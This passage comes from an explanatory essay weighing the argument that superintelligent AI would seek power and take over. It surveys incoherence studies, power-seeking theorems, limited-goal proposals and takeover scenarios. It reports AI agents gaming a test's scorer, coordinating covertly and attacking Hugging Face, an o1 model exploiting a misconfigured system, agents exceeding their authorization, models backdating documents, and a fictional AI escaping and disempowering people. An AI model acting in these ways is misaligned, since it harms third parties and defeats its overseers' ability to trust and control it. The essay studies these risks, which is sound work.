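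Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions usually need more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were noticeably less consistent.

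The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the errors of larger models were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller ones, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

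Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This supports Amodei's complaint that pessimists assume a single coherent goal that researchers do not observe. But the finding is weak evidence about superintelligence, partly because error-incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. If a model's squared bias fell from 0.30 to 0.03 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.07, its error-incoherence would rise from 25% to 70%, even though the model had improved on both.

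The design also makes some dangerous goals hard to detect. A scheming model would try to answer the science questions correctly, so its errors would reveal little about its goal. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the rewards behind their tasks were mostly sound. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting error, bias_spec, would come to dominate, because more capable models would make fewer of the other errors but not of this one. A very capable model would then reliably pursue the mistaken target.

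Incoherence may also be fixable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An agent often can't undo an action and try again, but it can check a plan many times before acting, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at this.

### Agents in a cybersecurity test

Over several days in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents were meant to work in isolation. Mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents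 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' main purpose was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

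These agents were much more persistent than a simple reading of the "hot mess" result would suggest. They divided up the work, and some of them coordinated hundreds of others. They were also often confused. Some came into conflict with each other, and some ran experiments that crashed their own systems. But sharing results may have helped the group correct individual mistakes, much as averaging answers did for o4-mini. An AI that isn't perfectly coherent could still do serious damage if enough copies of it worked towards roughly the same end.

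However, these agents do not fit the description of a maximiser well. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Their common aim was to pass a test, and the report gives no evidence of any larger ambition. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that although the agents tried to disguise their cheating from the automatic scorer, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. These conclusions rest on about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read them.

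The behaviour looks like the result of rewarding a proxy, since the agents pursued a passing score at the expense of the test's purpose. But the investigators did not examine how it arose in training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent". Training that rewards a model for not giving up could plausibly produce agents that look for a way round any obstacle, including an impossible task, without giving them a single final goal.

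## Why many goals favour gathering resources

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so in an attempt to pass a test, not out of hostility to the company. According to the argument's third premise, a superintelligence would be in a similar position whatever its ultimate goal, because more matter, energy, computing power or money would nearly always help it achieve that goal.

Thorstad separates three claims that defenders of this premise often treat as one. The weakest is that power and resources would help an agent reach its goal, for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents will actually seek them. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that agents will seek so much that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The weaker claims can be true without the strongest. For example, almost everyone could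 use more money and most adults work for it, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

### Two lists of shared goals

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In his account, such an AI will study its own workings and improve itself. It will express its goals as a utility function, then protect that function from changes and its measure of success from corruption. It will also protect itself from damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

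Steve Omohundro's standard example, a chess-playing robot, reappears in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). The robot needs computers to run its algorithms, and money would let it buy chess books and hire tutors. It may also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one matters less.

Bostrom gave a similar list in 2012, in the paper that named the orthogonality thesis. His five shared goals are surviving, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't have an urge to fill in tax returns, for example, but most do it because failing to would interfere with almost everything else they want.

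### Paperclips, proofs and cures

Making paperclips takes metal and energy. Bostrom adds less direct uses for resources that would apply to almost any goal, such as backup systems, defences and computers for working out better plans.

Even an AI whose only goal is to find a mathematical proof has reason to gather resources, because the search takes computing power. Turner (2022) goes through the reasoning in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The AI compares plans by how likely each is to produce a proof. Suppose that one data centre gives it a 60% chance, ten give it 90%, and all the computers on Earth give it 99%. If nothing else counts, the best plan is to use every computer, including those in hospitals, because leaving any out would lower the chance of a proof.

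The same reasoning applies to goals that people share, such as minimising deaths from malaria. An AI with that goal would have a use for laboratories, factories, money and influence over governments, and a reason to avoid being shut down before it finished. People might welcome all this in moderation, but if the AI counted only malaria deaths, it would take money from a cancer ward whenever that saved one more malaria patient, even if ten cancer patients died as a result.

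Some goals don't favour gathering resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. Bostrom also accepts that gathering resources can not be worth the effort, especially for an agent with poor technology or strong rivals. Even intelligence can stop being useful. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain.

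Bostrom expects that an advanced machine with no rivals would need much less effort to gather resources. Once it had built one successful self-copying space probe, copies of that probe could gather material from star after star with almost no further effort from the machine. Even a small benefit would then justify the expansion. This does not settle whether a limited goal would eventually make the machine stop.

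The idea that resources help with a goal is also less clear than it seems. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The paper considers two accounts, raising the probability of achieving the goal and fitting the goal in some suitable way, and finds both inadequate. The examples above use the first account, which is natural for a maximiser but may not suit an agent that reasons differently.

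### One ending or three

A few examples cannot show that most goals favour gathering resources, so mathematicians have tried to prove results about goals in general. A small example illustrates the main idea.

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. Behind the left door it shuts down for good. Behind the right door it can settle permanently into any one of three states, such as guarding a warehouse, painting a fence or sitting in a charging dock. Nobody knows what the robot wants, so assume that the values it puts on the four end states, including being shut down, are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

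Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest value, so being off is best one time in four, and the best state is behind the right door three times in four. If the right door led to n end states, that chance would be n/(n + 1), or 99.9% when n is 1,000. The robot avoids the left door because the best state is usually behind the right one, not because it fears death or enjoys power.

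Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind. They used Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. They define an agent's power in state s as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

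POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot influence it. The factor in front turns the total into a kind of average per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

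Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A robot standing just inside the right door has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards. Going right therefore increases the robot's power.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the robot were rewarded only for being off, it would by this definition have the most power when off. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. If the four end states are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign these values. Being off gets the 10 in six of them, and going right is best in the other 18.

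Their theorems require a symmetry in which the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. That is, if the labels of the states in the smaller branch were swapped with those of some states in the larger branch, the agent could do everything in the larger branch that it could do in the smaller one. For the robot, swapping "off" with "dock" is enough. If a reward function makes the left door best, swapping the rewards of those two states gives a reward function that makes the right door best. Every shuffling of the rewards that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right one, so the left door can't be best under a majority of shufflings.

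This pairing guarantees only that at least half of the shufflings favour the larger branch. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the figure to at least three-quarters for a small environment with one off state and three other places to stay. In Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

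### What the theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues write that they have not proved that a superintelligence will seek power. The agents they study choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, and the results about avoiding shutdown apply to agents that care about average reward over unlimited time. In his dissertation, Turner reports similar results for a wide range of imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. It remains a conjecture that agents that keep their options open will also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

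Gaining more power is not always worth the delay, either. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a position with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the position with less power is the better move two times in three, because the agent reaches most goals sooner that way.

Thorstad has a more basic objection to counting states. Suppose the robot's designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states the robot can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep slightly differently. If Dreamland has nine states, nine of the twelve end states are behind the left door, and the same calculation now gives a three in four chance that the robot goes there. Anyone who trusts the calculation should conclude that Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. But we cannot learn much from the number of states about what a clever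 machine will do if it would see no real difference between Dreamland and being off.

The counting argument is hard to defend against this objection, but the informal argument still holds. A paperclip maximiser would be indifferent between all nine kinds of sheep-counting because none of them produces paperclips. It would avoid Dreamland, as it would avoid being switched off, because it can make paperclips only in the outside world. This reply works for any goal that needs continuing work there. It does not show how many goals are like that, or how likely a real machine is to have one.

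Thorstad also doubts that we can predict how an actual agent will behave by shuffling its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he does not think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of crimes he might commit would mean that most shufflings of his values favour some crime, but it would not make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, if a machine that has learned from reasonable training data prefers being off to harming people, that is not just luck.

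Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, so some shufflings are more likely than others, but they suspect that rewards which don't encourage dangerous power-seeking may be hard to find. Turner separately points out that a system trained with reward need not have reward as its goal. This weakens the link further, since a theorem about reward functions may not describe a trained system's goals. The theorems are most useful to people who know little about the machine's goals, and how uncertain people should be depends on how training shapes those goals.

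### A weaker pull towards power

Gallow also assumes that nobody knows the machine's goals, but he finds a much weaker tendency to gather resources. He first distinguishes whether something is useful to have from whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could gather resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires. He is partly right, but a more capable machine can use less energy on a project and run a lower risk of failure, whatever it wants.

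In Gallow's model, the machine gives a random value to every way the whole world could turn out. Every world has the same expected value, and knowing one world's value doesn't help predict another's. The machine chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In a single choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, each act is equally likely to have the higher expected utility.

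With three or more acts, the odds can differ. If the values of all worlds follow the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the expected utility of an act A has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σ P(w | A)²)

where the sum runs over every world w that might result. An act with one certain result has a standard deviation of σ. An act with a hundred equally likely results has only σ/10, because the good and bad possibilities mostly cancel out. Its expected utility will usually be close to average, so it will rarely be the best of several acts, or the worst.

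The machine is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be mild. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being best. The bias also doesn't clearly favour survival, since a new and disruptive machine might leave more to chance by staying on than by shutting down.

Gallow also finds that, in decisions with several stages, the machine is biased towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that give it more choices later. The second bias resembles Turner's result. Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival, resources or power, though it may coincide with one in particular cases. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

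Gallow's conclusion depends heavily on what he means by a random goal. A machine with such a goal might rank a world with a million paperclips very high and one with a million and one very low. The usual examples involve more orderly goals, where more paperclips or fewer malaria deaths are always better, and extra resources usually help to achieve them. Such goals favour gathering resources more strongly than those in Gallow's model. But anyone who relies on them is assuming that the machine would have goals of this kind, and needs evidence that training tends to produce them.

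### When power is worth a gamble

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the idea of shared goals. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could do at least slightly better whatever it wanted, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, although he admits that this idealises them a good deal.

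Gallow warns that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. Power that costs nothing is never a disadvantage, but neither are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results are not trivial, because they also imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1. The agent expects u if it leaves things as they are, v if it tries to gain power and succeeds, and 0 if it fails. If the probability of failure is p, trying is worthwhile when

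(1 − p) × v > u

An agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so v is close to 1. To gain such power, the agent will accept any risk of failure below about 1 − u, where u is the value it expects under human control. A machine that expects 0.1 would accept almost a 90% chance of failure, while one that expects 0.95 would refuse any risk above about 5%. A machine that is already getting most of what it wants is therefore much less dangerous than one that isn't, even if both would like more power.

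Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that wants only to bring about one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Neither position is more powerful for every goal, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goal cannot predict its choice.

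This limitation matters less when agents can gain near-absolute power, because almost every agent could then achieve its favourite outcome. It matters more in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for so much power and seeking it is risky. Tarsney doesn't claim that real machines will have random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to train them not to seek power. But he points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence tends to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

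### Taking power from people

An agent that wants more power may still not take it from people. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest that a machine will resist being switched off, but do not show that it would try to overpower people. Such resistance helps to explain why people might fail to stop a machine that is already trying to overpower them.

He acknowledges that this gap would close if a machine could protect itself from shutdown only by disempowering everyone who might shut it down, because avoiding shutdown would then lead to catastrophe. But it might have easier options, such as hiding copies of itself, as Omohundro's chess robot would, or making itself too useful to shut down. These would protect it only while people left it alone, so the danger depends on how hard people would try to stop it and how easily it could defeat them.

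Another difficulty is that a machine might have other values that outweigh its wish for power. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank, which he would not do because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare the machine to a country, which can seek power without obliterating rival countries because it also cares at least modestly about their people.

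Thorstad accepts that training will probably give machines somewhat undesirable goals, but he thinks an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be very unlikely to overthrow humanity. He argues that a machine would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about something else that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm. He thinks that known failures of training are far milder than this, and that more capable systems with broader training should make fewer such mistakes.

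A modest concern for people may not stop a maximiser from disempowering them. Suppose that an AI values each paperclip at one unit and considers the disempowerment of humanity as bad as losing a trillion paperclips. It would refuse to overthrow humanity for a billion paperclips. But about a third of the Earth's mass is iron, enough for roughly 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, which the AI would value about two million billion times as much as avoiding humanity's disempowerment. A concern large enough for everyday decisions could therefore fail completely when the AI has a chance to take the whole planet. The comparison would change if additional paperclips became less valuable to the AI, or if it refused to harm people no matter how many paperclips it could gain.

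The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim that agents will sometimes pursue an instrumental goal at other people's expense. Many of the agents joined the attack knowing that it was unethical, so it also counts against relying on moral understanding alone, as Thorstad's argument sometimes seems to do. But it is weak evidence that such systems would try to disempower humanity.

Tarsney adds that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the toppings. They would lose that power if they wanted different things and refused to give way. Competition for materials is harder to avoid, since steel made into paperclips can't also be used in a bridge.

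## Whether a limited goal would keep the machine small

The competition for steel would matter much less if the machine's goal were to make only a few paperclips. The argument's fourth premise is that the goal has no stopping point, so the natural fix is to specify a number. Bostrom tried several versions of this fix in *Superintelligence* and found a way for each to fail. He argued that it is much easier to believe you have found a fix than to find one, though he did not claim that none exists.

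### A million paperclips

If the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, the machine has a reason to keep going, because extra paperclips do no harm and protect against a miscount. A goal of exactly a million removes the reason to make spares, but the machine can still check its work endlessly, like Bostrom's maximiser with its 32 paperclips. Bostrom also considers a range of 999,000 to 1,001,000. Small counting errors then no longer matter, but the machine still can't rule out faulty sensors or false memories.

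A maximiser would keep checking whether it had met its goal, because each check would raise its expected utility. Suppose utility is 1 if the goal is met and 0 if it isn't. A machine that is 99.99% sure of success gets an expected utility of 0.9999 if it stops. If another check would find and correct nine-tenths of any remaining errors, checking raises that to 0.99999, so the maximiser checks. Each further check adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so the machine never has a reason to stop, even if the next check needs a computer the size of a planet.

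This result assumes that checking does not lower the machine's utility. If each check lowered it by 0.000001, the machine would make two more checks and then stop, because the third would add less utility than it took away. But a drawback of checking limits the machine only if its utility function counts that drawback. An electricity bill will not restrain a machine whose utility function ignores money, and a machine whose utility function counts only its own effort may still choose an easy check that is disastrous for a city.

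With a limited goal, even a slight concern for people can be enough to restrain the machine. Once it is 99.99% sure of success, further checking can add at most one ten-thousandth of the goal's value to its expected utility, so it would leave people alone if it valued doing so more than that. An open-ended maximiser could gain enough paperclips by taking the planet to outweigh a concern for people worth a trillion paperclips. Even a machine with no concern for people might stop checking early if it were still weak, because seizing a power grid to run more checks could start a fight in which people destroyed the paperclips. That may be more likely than a mistake that a thousand recounts had missed.

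### Deadlines

The machine keeps checking partly because it can still correct a failure. If the goal has a deadline, such as having a million paperclips at midnight tonight, nothing the machine does afterwards can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. Gallow's machine, whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible, has no deadline. It would fetch the milk first, but could then spend for ever making sure that the milk had arrived.

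A deadline limits how long the machine has a reason to act, which rules out long projects such as taking Mercury apart, but a powerful machine might still do great harm before the deadline. A limited goal also offers less protection if it recurs. A machine that must make a million paperclips every year has a reason to survive and guard its factory indefinitely, although it also has a reason to avoid gambles that might ruin next year's production.

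### Machines that accept "good enough"

Bostrom's last variant keeps the goal but changes how the machine chooses a plan. A satisficer might accept the first plan it found with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Building one factory would probably be enough. But the first plan it found might be to make success as likely as possible, whatever that takes. The machine would adopt that plan because it passes the 95% test and the rule sets no limit on damage.

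In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a satisficer might not stay a satisficer, because building a maximiser is a satisfactory way to reach most goals. A very lazy person who could create tireless genies might find that easier than doing the work. Similarly, a lazy machine might build a successor that wasn't lazy, or rewrite its own code.

This shows that the satisficer's rule permits such a plan, but the machine might not choose it. A machine that considered small, familiar plans first would usually reach the plan to run a factory before the plan to build a tireless successor. That order may change as AI systems get better at building AI, because writing a capable successor might take only minutes and be easier than running a factory.

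Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that a successor with different preferences may spend resources on outcomes its maker does not want, which could deter a machine from building one. Whether this would deter a lazy machine depends on its goal. If it wants exactly a million paperclips, a successor that makes as many as possible would defeat that goal. If it wants at least a million, it has no reason to avoid building a successor that covers the Earth with factories, so a machine with a limited goal is safer than one that only limits its effort.

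### One unlimited want among many

Yudkowsky expects training to produce a mixture of strange wants, perhaps a hundred. He argues that if the machine could always satisfy just one of them a little better with "one more erg of energy", it would have a reason to enclose the whole Sun. He also thinks such unlimited wants are simpler than limited ones, because a limit on space, time or effort is an extra part that training would have to build.

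If a machine's wants are independent, having more of them makes it much more likely that at least one is unlimited. If each of a hundred wants had a 5% chance of being unlimited, the chance that all of them were limited would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance that all were limited would be about 90%. Nobody knows the real figure, and the wants would probably not be independent, because the same training shapes all of them. Training that taught a machine to finish one kind of task and stop might teach it to stop in general.

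The machine would also have to weigh an unlimited want against its other wants. If it has satisfied ninety-nine wants and enclosing the Sun would not disturb them, it will act next on the hundredth, unlimited one. But if one of the ninety-nine is for people to go on living as they choose, enclosing the Sun would frustrate it. Yudkowsky's condition is therefore sufficient only if none of the machine's other wants gives it a strong enough reason not to enclose the Sun.

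### Whether companies would keep an easygoing machine

Yudkowsky's third argument is that even if most AIs were content with little, companies would keep building them until they had one that wasn't. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. The company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would continue.

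Yudkowsky supports this with an incident from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. He attributes this persistence to training that rewarded the model for solving hard problems, which taught it to notice errors, back up and try another way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later showed persistence on a far larger scale.

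However, working persistently at a task is different from pursuing it without limit. An accountant can work hard on a tax return and go home when it is finished. A customer who ordered a million paperclips would not pay for a billion, so companies have a commercial reason to build systems that stop. The argument is stronger for work with no natural end, such as running a business or curing ageing, because somebody can always profit from doing more. It gives a good reason to expect companies to build persistent machines for such work, but a weaker one to expect those machines to keep going after people tell them to stop.

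### Whether a capable agent must be a maximiser

All these worries would be more serious if every sufficiently capable agent had to be a maximiser. One argument that it would have to be starts with someone who prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. Such a person would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original apple, three pence poorer. Yudkowsky uses this style of reasoning in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. A theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions will act as if it were maximising expected utility. If breaking any of these conditions lets others exploit an agent, and capable machines avoid exploitation, then capable machines will act like maximisers.

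Bales rejects each part of this argument. One of the four conditions is continuity, which implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome for the chance of a better one. Nobody has shown that breaking this condition leads to a guaranteed loss. The closest argument shows only that the agent might pay a penny to avoid a risk, however tiny the risk is.

He also doubts that capable machines would avoid every possible way of being exploited. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those of the fruit-swapper. If Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards get by because rivals seldom have a chance to exploit this. Swindlers usually rely on false information, which also works on perfect maximisers.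 Making a machine's preferences perfectly consistent would take effort that developers could spend on its other abilities.

Bales's last objection, the most relevant here, is that any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. Even the fruit-swapper might be a maximiser, if it values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. A machine that makes a million paperclips, counts them once and switches itself off is also a maximiser if its utility function rewards exactly that behaviour. Predicting whether a machine would stop therefore requires knowing what kind of goal it has. Bales suggests that the worrying goals are "broadly-scoped" ones, such as winning chess games with no limit on when, where or how many.

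He still expects development to push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. This is reason enough to take the checking problem seriously, but it does not show that every capable machine would have an unlimited goal.

### Costs on impact and rules about actions

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, use "goal engineering" to mean the search for a final goal that would be safe to give an AI. Their candidate is being shut down. Developers could get such a machine to work by making shutdown the reward for finishing a task. The machine would have little reason to gather resources for the distant future, but it might try to make sure nobody ever switched it on again, which could become another endless check.

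Another approach charges the machine for its effects on the world. It would maximise

U − λ × D

where U is the value of the paperclips, D measures how much the machine has changed the world, and λ sets the price of change. Turner's dissertation proposes measuring D by how far an action alters the machine's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. This targets power directly, because seizing a power station would help with almost any goal and so carry a high price. The method reduced side effects in simple simulated worlds. In the real world, developers would have to choose λ well. If it is too low, the machine can afford to do great harm, and if it is too high, the machine does nothing useful.

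Rules that restrict actions avoid this choice. A machine can perfectly obey a rule such as "never use a computer without permission" by doing nothing. But it must treat the rule as a limit on its own actions. If its goal were to minimise rule violations in the world, it might take control of everyone to prevent them.

Current AI agents do not follow such rules reliably. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents on long tasks kept to the data, tools, scope and time their users had authorised. Three models overstepped in more than half of their runs. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of its attempts at that task, so chance is unlikely to explain the failures. A rule that would limit a machine in principle can still fail because training did not make the machine follow it.

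### Language models asked to stay within bounds

For some goals, too much is as bad as too little, as with body temperature or food. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced simulated environments for testing whether AI agents can handle such goals. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used simpler versions to test two small language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each task had ten runs of 100 steps. At each step, the model was given the current quantities, chose how much to consume or harvest, and received a reward, reported as text.

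In one task, two models each had to keep a single internal quantity near a target by eating potatoes, while random changes pushed the quantity up and down. Both mostly succeeded. When they had to keep two independent quantities near their targets, they often started well and then drove one far past its target. In the most extreme published example, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption by five units at a time from step 31, with a few interruptions. By the end, a quantity with a target of 100 was at about 11,000.

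Another task let the model divide ten units a step between two goals with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the same goal, and it finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. A hint that balance was beneficial improved the results but did not prevent every failure. In a fourth task, harvesting a crop that regrew, one model tended to take too much, while the other left plenty but changed its harvest size needlessly.

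Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often the models failed. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta on the same experiments, explains that averages would hide the pattern, because runs fail at different times and can favour opposite goals. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but it doesn't rule out counting failures. The paper calls the failures systematic, whereas Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, writes that models "occasionally flip" and plans to measure the rate. Ten runs would give only a rough estimate, since five failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

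The experiments show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then ignore it. They are weaker evidence that language models are maximisers underneath. A maximiser would try to increase its reward, but Pihlakas notes that these models carried on even after the rewards turned negative. Consumption that rises from 65 to 70 to 75 looks more like a model continuing a number pattern than pursuing a goal. In a later abstract, *BioBlue* favours a similar explanation: models increasingly copy their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. It does not explain why this happened only when there were two goals.

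An engineering experiment fits the same explanation. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), a language model divided transmission power among eight radio channels to make each carry about the same amount of information. Halfway through a 300-step run, the researchers swapped the strong and weak channels, and the model reversed its priorities at its next decision. It saw only the current state, so it had no record of its own actions to copy. But it made a decision only every twenty steps, and the task was different, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

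Newer models can also follow a bad precedent. *History Anchors* (2026) describes a scenario in which a student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses and an adviser asks for the raw data. In the control condition, 16 of 17 models handed it over. When the scenario stressed consistency with the earlier behaviour, 13 switched to an unsafe choice, and nine of those backdated a document to make the exclusions look planned. If this kind of copying caused the BioBlue failures, clearing the model's history or repeating its instructions might prevent them, but neither would restrain a machine that was really pursuing more.

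## Whether one AI system could gain enough power

The argument's fifth premise is that an AI that wanted the whole Earth could take control of it. Neither scenario describes how this would happen. Nobody can stop the paperclip machine when it starts converting the planet, and the machines around the Sun have no human rivals. Writers on AI risk call the missing step an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs.

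For one AI system to take over, its abilities would probably have to improve too quickly for people to react. It would have to get so far ahead that rival AIs, companies and governments could not stop it even by working together. It would also need control of physical industry, because it could not make paperclips by thinking alone.

### Why one machine might win

A person takes decades to become an expert, but a company can copy a trained model onto as many computers as it can afford. The copies can share what they learn and work all night. They may also think much faster than people. At MIRI's figure of ten thousand times human speed, a machine could do 27 years of thinking in a day.

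Such a machine could do AI research and design a better AI, which would then be better at designing the next one. Yudkowsky expected this loop to run away, an event he called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, a fast and local increase in capability that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

Whether the loop runs away depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that the first doubling of research ability takes a year, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, then take

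1 + r + r² + … + r⁹ years

If ideas become scarce faster than the researchers improve, r is above 1. The ten doublings take 26 years at r = 1.2, four and a half years at r = 0.8, and two years at r = 0.5, with the last doubling at r = 0.5 taking 17 hours. Yudkowsky's forecast can therefore be right only if r is well below 1 or the first doubling is very short. Nobody knows the true value of r, and it could rise if a shortage of chips slowed research.

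Rapid growth would also turn a small lead into a large one. A system six months ahead of a rival on the same path would be 2.8 times as capable if ability doubled every four months, 64 times as capable if it doubled every month, and tens of millions of times as capable if it doubled every week.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how an AI might take over. A company sets a new AI called Sable to work on unsolved mathematics problems, using a huge number of chips. Sable works out that it could better pursue its own strange aims outside the company's control, and hides this. It escapes onto other computers, raises money and gets people to work for it. Later it designs a virus that causes cancers, and people give it more computing power and robots because they need it to find treatments. Eventually it no longer depends on human workers and has no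 reason to keep them.

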